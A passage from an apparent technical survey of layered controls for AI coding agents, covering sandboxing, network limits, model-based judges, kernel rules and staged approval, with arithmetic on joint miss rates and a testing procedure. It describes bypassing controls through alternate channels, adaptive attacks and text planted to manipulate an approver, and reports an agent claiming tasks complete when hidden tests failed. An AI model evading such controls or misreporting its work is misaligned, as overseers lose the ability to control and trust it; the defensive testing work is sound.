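| A model judging text | The user's request and the tool calls | Moderate; low if the code is not in the conversation | 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test | 0.4% of ordinary calls | One or two model calls per action |
| Kernel rules that track earlier events | File, process and network events | High where a hook exists | 23% of violations in *ActPlane*'s test | 18 of 76 borderline runs | 1.9% to 8.4% more running time |
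| Staging before approval | The actual changes and attempted connections | High for effects that occur during the run | Delayed harm, and effects that cannot wait | 1.0% of safe twins in Wu and colleagues' test | About 0.5 s per allowed command, plus 3 s for the approver |

### An order for the layers

A sensible order settles as much as possible before anybody has to judge what an action means:

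1. Grant the agent only the files, tokens and operations that the task needs, and isolate it from whatever else is on the machine. `cleanup.py` could get write access to `build/cache` and read access to the rest of the project.
2. Remove the network and add back the necessary destinations. The script needs only the chat service, with a token for one channel.
3. Apply text rules and a model's judgement to the actions that are still possible, such as deleting a cache file that took two days to compute.
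4. Stage the effects that nobody can undo, and decide on them from the actual changes. In the cleanup case, these are the chat message and the deletion of any file without a backup.

The first two steps still work if the model follows an attacker's instructions. But Pirch and colleagues warn that a sandbox works only if all relevant effects pass through it, and that an attacker can avoid a limit on one channel by using another. Limits on outgoing traffic should therefore cover browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and added tools. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered traffic at this level.

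Early limits also leave fewer decisions for the later steps. In KAIROS, each approval covers a single effect. If the agent uses the same untrusted value again, KAIROS has to defer that effect too, and Hempel and colleagues found that such delays add up in long tasks. If a narrow permission already blocks an action, the system doesn't have to hold it or ask anyone about it.

Steps 3 and 4 can be combined for shell commands. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the observed effects and 3.3 seconds without them, so most of the delay came from the model call. The trial run added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. A developer who already uses a model to judge each command could have it judge the effects as well. Fixed text rules are still worth applying first, because they can stop an obvious mistake with almost no overhead.

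A later layer should be able to add a refusal but not cancel an earlier one. KAIROS applies this rule to its oracle. If a model can approve a retry outside the sandbox, the protection the sandbox provides is limited by that model's judgement.

### What each layer should pass on

The layers work better together if each one receives facts that it cannot observe directly. The authority layer should give the text check a list of the permissions it granted. If the list shows that `cleanup.py` cannot touch the datasets, the text check can focus on the cache and the message.

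The harness should give every tool call an identifier and record which process the call started, so that somebody can trace a kernel event back to the call. In guardscope, tool requests carry identifiers and the controls copy these into their logs, so a developer can match each decision with the action it was about.

Any check that judges intent needs the user's own words, even when one agent instructs another. Within a subagent, as with CaMeL, the main agent's instructions look like a user's request, so Anthropic has auto mode's classifier review the task when the main agent delegates it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the result comes back, in case something the subagent read redirected it. If this second review finds a problem, the main agent receives a warning with the result.

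The approver needs a short account of the effects in the sandbox. Caper's raw traces on SABER had a median size of 62.5 KB per command, and its summaries had a median of 0.9 KB. A summary lists changed files with extracts of the changes, attempted connections, the command's output, and the files the process had read beforehand. It includes the type of any detected secret but not the value. It also includes the number of omitted events, so the approver can distinguish an uneventful run from an incomplete record. Without the extracts of file changes, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

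For `cleanup.py`, such a summary would list the 41 deletions in `build/datasets` and the script's attempt to reach the chat service after reading `build.log`. Because the script runs with the network off, the message would probably be missing, as with Cordon, and the agent would have to post it separately.

The wording of these facts matters when a language model receives them. Hempel and colleagues describe where a value came from, for example that it came from a certain file and not from the user's message. They avoid the label "untrusted" because a model tends to read it as a verdict.

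Giving the judge more information also gives an attacker more ways to influence it. Caper's approver receives extracts from files and tool outputs, and is told to treat them as evidence and not to follow any instructions in them. Wu and colleagues did not test the approver against text planted to manipulate it. Paths, counts and destinations are safer to pass on than free text, although a file name can also contain an instruction.

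### How many blocks are correct

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A check misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode. On average it produces

$$10 \times 0.83 = 8.3 \text{ correct blocks} \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ false blocks}$$

Only about one block in six is correct, even though the check correctly allows about 99.6% of harmless actions. With 100 harmful actions instead of 10, the check would make 83 correct blocks and about 40 false ones. The number of harmful actions is an assumption, and Anthropic measured its two rates on separate sets of actions, so the calculation is an illustration, not a forecast for auto mode.

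False blocks do less damage if the agent can recover from them. Anthropic counts a false block in auto mode as a setback of a single retry. The same 40 blocks would be much worse if each one woke an engineer at night.

This calculation is useful only if the harmless actions in the test resemble ordinary work. ActPlane disturbed 24% of the compliant runs in its test, and at that rate it would disturb about 2,400 of the 9,990 harmless actions. But the researchers designed those runs to come close to breaking a rule, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower, though we can't tell from that test by how much.

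### When two checks miss the same actions

Now add a second check that misses 23% of harmful actions, roughly ActPlane's rate, and block an action if either check objects. If the misses are independent, both checks miss a harmful action with probability

$$0.17 \times 0.23 \approx 3.9\%$$

If the second check misses everything that the first one misses, the joint rate stays at 17% and the second check adds nothing. In general, for miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the joint rate $m_{12}$ satisfies

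$$\max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1) \;\le\; m_{12} \;\le\; \min(m_1, m_2)$$

Here both checks could miss the same harmful action anywhere from 0 to 17% of the time. The range is 4 to 17% if their misses are somewhere between independent and completely overlapping. The two miss rates come from different tests with different kinds of violation, so they cannot narrow this range.

Combining checks can also add false blocks. If the second check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together would block between 40 and 80 of every 10,000, depending on how much their false blocks overlap. Auto mode's two internal stages reduce false blocks instead, because an action is blocked only if both stages flag it.

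The one good measurement of two checks on the same commands comes from the experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, in which Anthropic's auto mode missed 116 and the human testers missed 910. If the misses had been independent, both checks would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110, close to the maximum of 116. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Some of the overlap may be due to commands that did not look dangerous.

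Two checks that use the same language model may overlap even more. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had pairs of agents run 18,000 two-step missions in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Using two different models significantly weakened the link between the agents' failures. Choosing the second model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

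These were failures to meet a task's rules, not to stop an attack. The second agent also worked from the first one's output, which may explain part of the link. Hempel and colleagues' results show no clear penalty for using the same model as agent and judge. On a measure that combines stopped attacks with completed tasks, a mid-sized Qwen model scored 93.1 both when it judged itself and when a larger Qwen model judged it. But both models belong to the same family, and the test covered only banking tasks.

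Checks that use different information are more likely to miss different things. Anthropic makes this argument about auto mode's probe, which reads tool results, and its classifier, which does not. A text check and a kernel rule should complement each other similarly on deletions inside a script. They might both fail on the storage key, because neither receives the text of the message that `cleanup.py` sends.

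The only way to find out how often both checks miss a harmful action is to run them on the same harmful actions and count the joint misses. If there are none in $n$ independent trials, the true joint miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a joint miss. The trials have to use different attacks rather than repetitions of a few.

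### A test procedure

Protective settings need testing even when the documentation describes them. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses, which gives 400 combinations. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83, and could not settle the other 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off by default.

A test can use a copy of the real project with dummy datasets and a worthless key in the build log. It should include these steps:

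1. Start with an action that the policy must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues begin measuring only after the control has refused such an action and logged the refusal, because a control can be running without yet enforcing anything. In the cleanup case, the agent could try to delete a dummy dataset. The tester should then have the agent attempt the same deletion through every available path, including its file tools, a script and a background process.

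2. Compare the control's log with an independent kernel record. An action that appears in the kernel record but not in the log has bypassed the control. If the log reports a refusal, the kernel record should confirm that the deletion did not happen. The tester should also look in the chat channel for the worthless key, which the kernel record would not show.

3. Let attackers adapt to the defence. They should know the rules and be able to revise their attempts after each failure. KAIROS, for example, let through more adapted attacks (8.8%) than fixed ones (2.7%), though the models and tasks also differed. The defenders should repair what the attackers find and then test on new attacks that they have not seen, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic.

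4. Count the tasks that the agent completes correctly, without relying on its own report. In an experiment described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenAI's Codex worked through 36 steps. In 11 of them it reported the task complete although more than half of the hidden tests failed. The tests that Codex had written itself passed every time. Claude Code made no such false claim in its 18 reports of completion, so the problem varies between agents. The set of tasks should include safe twins of the attacks, such as a correctly configured `cleanup.py`, to expose a control that simply refuses everything.

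5. Repeat the test after any update to the kernel, harness, model or policy. ActPlane's kernel programs loaded on one Linux version in Toyoda and colleagues' tests but failed to load on two others, one newer and one older. Model-based checks can change just as quickly. When Anthropic published its comparison with Codex in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results.
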